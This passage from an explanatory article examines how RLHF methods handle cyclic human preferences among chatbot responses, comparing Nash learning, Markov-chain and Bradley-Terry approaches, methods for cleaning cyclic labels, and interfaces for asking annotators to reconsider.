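The mix is harder to justify when the inconsistency comes from one annotator. Someone who made a mistake would want to correct it, and someone following a threshold rule might have a view about what to do when all three options are available. Giving responses at random neither corrects the mistake nor takes that view into account. For the three kidney patients, the method amounts to drawing lots, which may be fair, but the respondent didn't choose it.

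The solution can also reduce an answer's share when the evidence for it gets stronger. Suppose A beats B in all ten judgments instead of eight. A's share falls from 43 to 33 percent and C's rises from 43 to 56 percent, because the mix has to balance A's larger gains against B with more of C, which loses to B. Small samples are another problem. If two of the six judgments for C over A had gone the other way, which could easily happen by chance, A would have a majority over both rivals and the chatbot would always give A.

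In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) object that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it prepares for an opponent who always picks the worst case. They propose starting from one response and repeatedly moving to another, where moves to preferred responses are more likely. The chatbot then gives each response with probability equal to the share of time spent on it.

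In practice, developers also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The table applies each method to the 8-8-6 example, assuming that the chatbot initially gives the three responses equally often. The last three rows use log-odds and equally strong pulls towards the starting behaviour, and the figures are rounded:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley-Terry score, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
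| Nash learning, no penalty | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Bradley-Terry score with penalty | 43% | 33% | 25% |
| Nash learning with penalty | 45% | 27% | 28% |
| Markov chain | 41% | 30% | 29% |

With this penalty, the three methods give similar results even though most of the variation in the data is cyclic. A weaker penalty would bring back the large differences. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part is small, Nash learning and the Markov chain both stay close to ordinary RLHF and correct for the cycles in nearly the same way. A developer whose data contain few cycles therefore has little to gain from either method.

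### Removing cycles from the training data

Other researchers remove contradictory comparisons before training. An ordinary reward model can't produce cyclic preferences, whatever data it is trained on, so removing contradictions can only change its scores. Their main experiments trained AI judges, which compare two responses directly and can produce contradictory preferences.

To repair the summary comparisons in which they had flipped 10 percent of the labels, Liu and colleagues ranked the summaries of each text by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. They then replaced the labels with every comparison that the ranking implied, which raised the number of comparisons from 14,800 to 30,900. A judge trained on the repaired data was free of cycles in 95.4 percent of groups of five, compared with 91.9 percent for one trained on the flipped data. Agreement with human annotators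 did not improve; it was 70.1 percent for the judge trained on the repaired data and 70.3 percent for the other.

Yu and colleagues cleaned comparisons made by Qwen2.5-Max. Within each group of responses linked by cycles, they ranked the responses by wins and discarded every comparison that disagreed with the ranking, about 20 percent of the data. They treated two responses with the same number of wins as tied. In the kidney cycle, each patient has one win, so this rule would discard all three answers, much as the transitive core leaves all three pairs unranked.

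By the paper's measure, the trained judges' intransitivity fell from 64.3 to 50.5 percent. Removing a random 20 percent of the data had little effect, so the improvement came from which comparisons were removed, not from the smaller dataset. Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

Both cleaning methods assume that a true order exists. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) proves that its method can recover the true order under certain conditions, including that such an order exists and has no cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) argues that a comparison belonging to many cycles is more likely to be wrong. In a majority cycle among three responses, no comparison is wrong, and counting cycles can't distinguish the comparisons because each belongs to exactly one.

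Developers can also remove inconsistent annotators instead of individual comparisons, but this may change whose values the model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful prompts were. Annotators whose inconsistency was below the median gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the others did. Dropping the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. The resulting verdicts might be more accurate, or they might only reflect the views of stricter people. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether the filtering improves a reward model.

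Mistakes in cleaning the labels could do disproportionate harm, because a repair algorithm is most likely to guess wrong when two responses are close in quality, which is also when people waver most. Wu swapped 30 percent of the labels in a dataset, choosing either the pairs where one response was clearly better or the closest pairs. Swapping the clear pairs left the reward model largely intact, while swapping the close ones nearly destroyed what it had learned. The usual accuracy check might not reveal the damage, since swapping 10 percent of labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

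### Asking annotators to reconsider

No published study appears to have shown annotators the cycles in their own comparisons of AI outputs and let them revise their answers, although the idea is old. *Specific Characteristics of Applying the Paired Comparison Method* (2009), a paper on consumer research, proposes software that checks for intransitive answers as they come in and shows the respondent the faulty one to correct, but a cycle alone isn't enough to identify which answer is faulty.

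The closest experiment in AI training is in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Its interface lets people compare groups of behaviours produced by an AI system. According to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the interface also shows people's earlier preferences as coloured lines. Experts made errors in 10.8 percent of their preferences with this interface and 12.8 percent when they saw only two behaviours at a time. Given 21 minutes with each interface, they trained better systems with the group interface in seven of ten sessions. The improvement may have come from seeing more behaviours at once, since the interface did not point out contradictions.

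Another of Wu's experiments suggests caution in showing respondents their earlier answers. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants did not notice 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and some praised the rejected response in detail. One called it "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

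Annotators who defend a choice they never made might also defend a mistake, or accept a correction they don't believe in. Wu's page made the swap hard to spot by showing only one response. A review screen should show all three responses in full and ask for a fresh judgment, without first telling annotators what they chose. Even then, the screen could influence the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) finds that interface design and training change the preferences people express even when the underlying reward stays the same.

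Finding the cycles would probably cost more than reviewing them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts with three responses each and currently pays for one comparison per prompt. Having one annotator compare all three pairs for each prompt would add 20,000 comparisons. If 16 percent of the sets were cyclic, as the 68 percent agreement rate implies, repeating all three comparisons for those sets would add another 4,800. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of items, which would show how serious the problem is before a developer pays to check everything.

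The extra comparisons would also distinguish inconsistent annotators from consistent ones who disagree with each other. If consistent annotators produce a majority cycle, a review can't resolve it unless someone changes their mind about which response is better. Otherwise, the developer has to choose a voting rule, mix the responses, or offer different users different chatbots.
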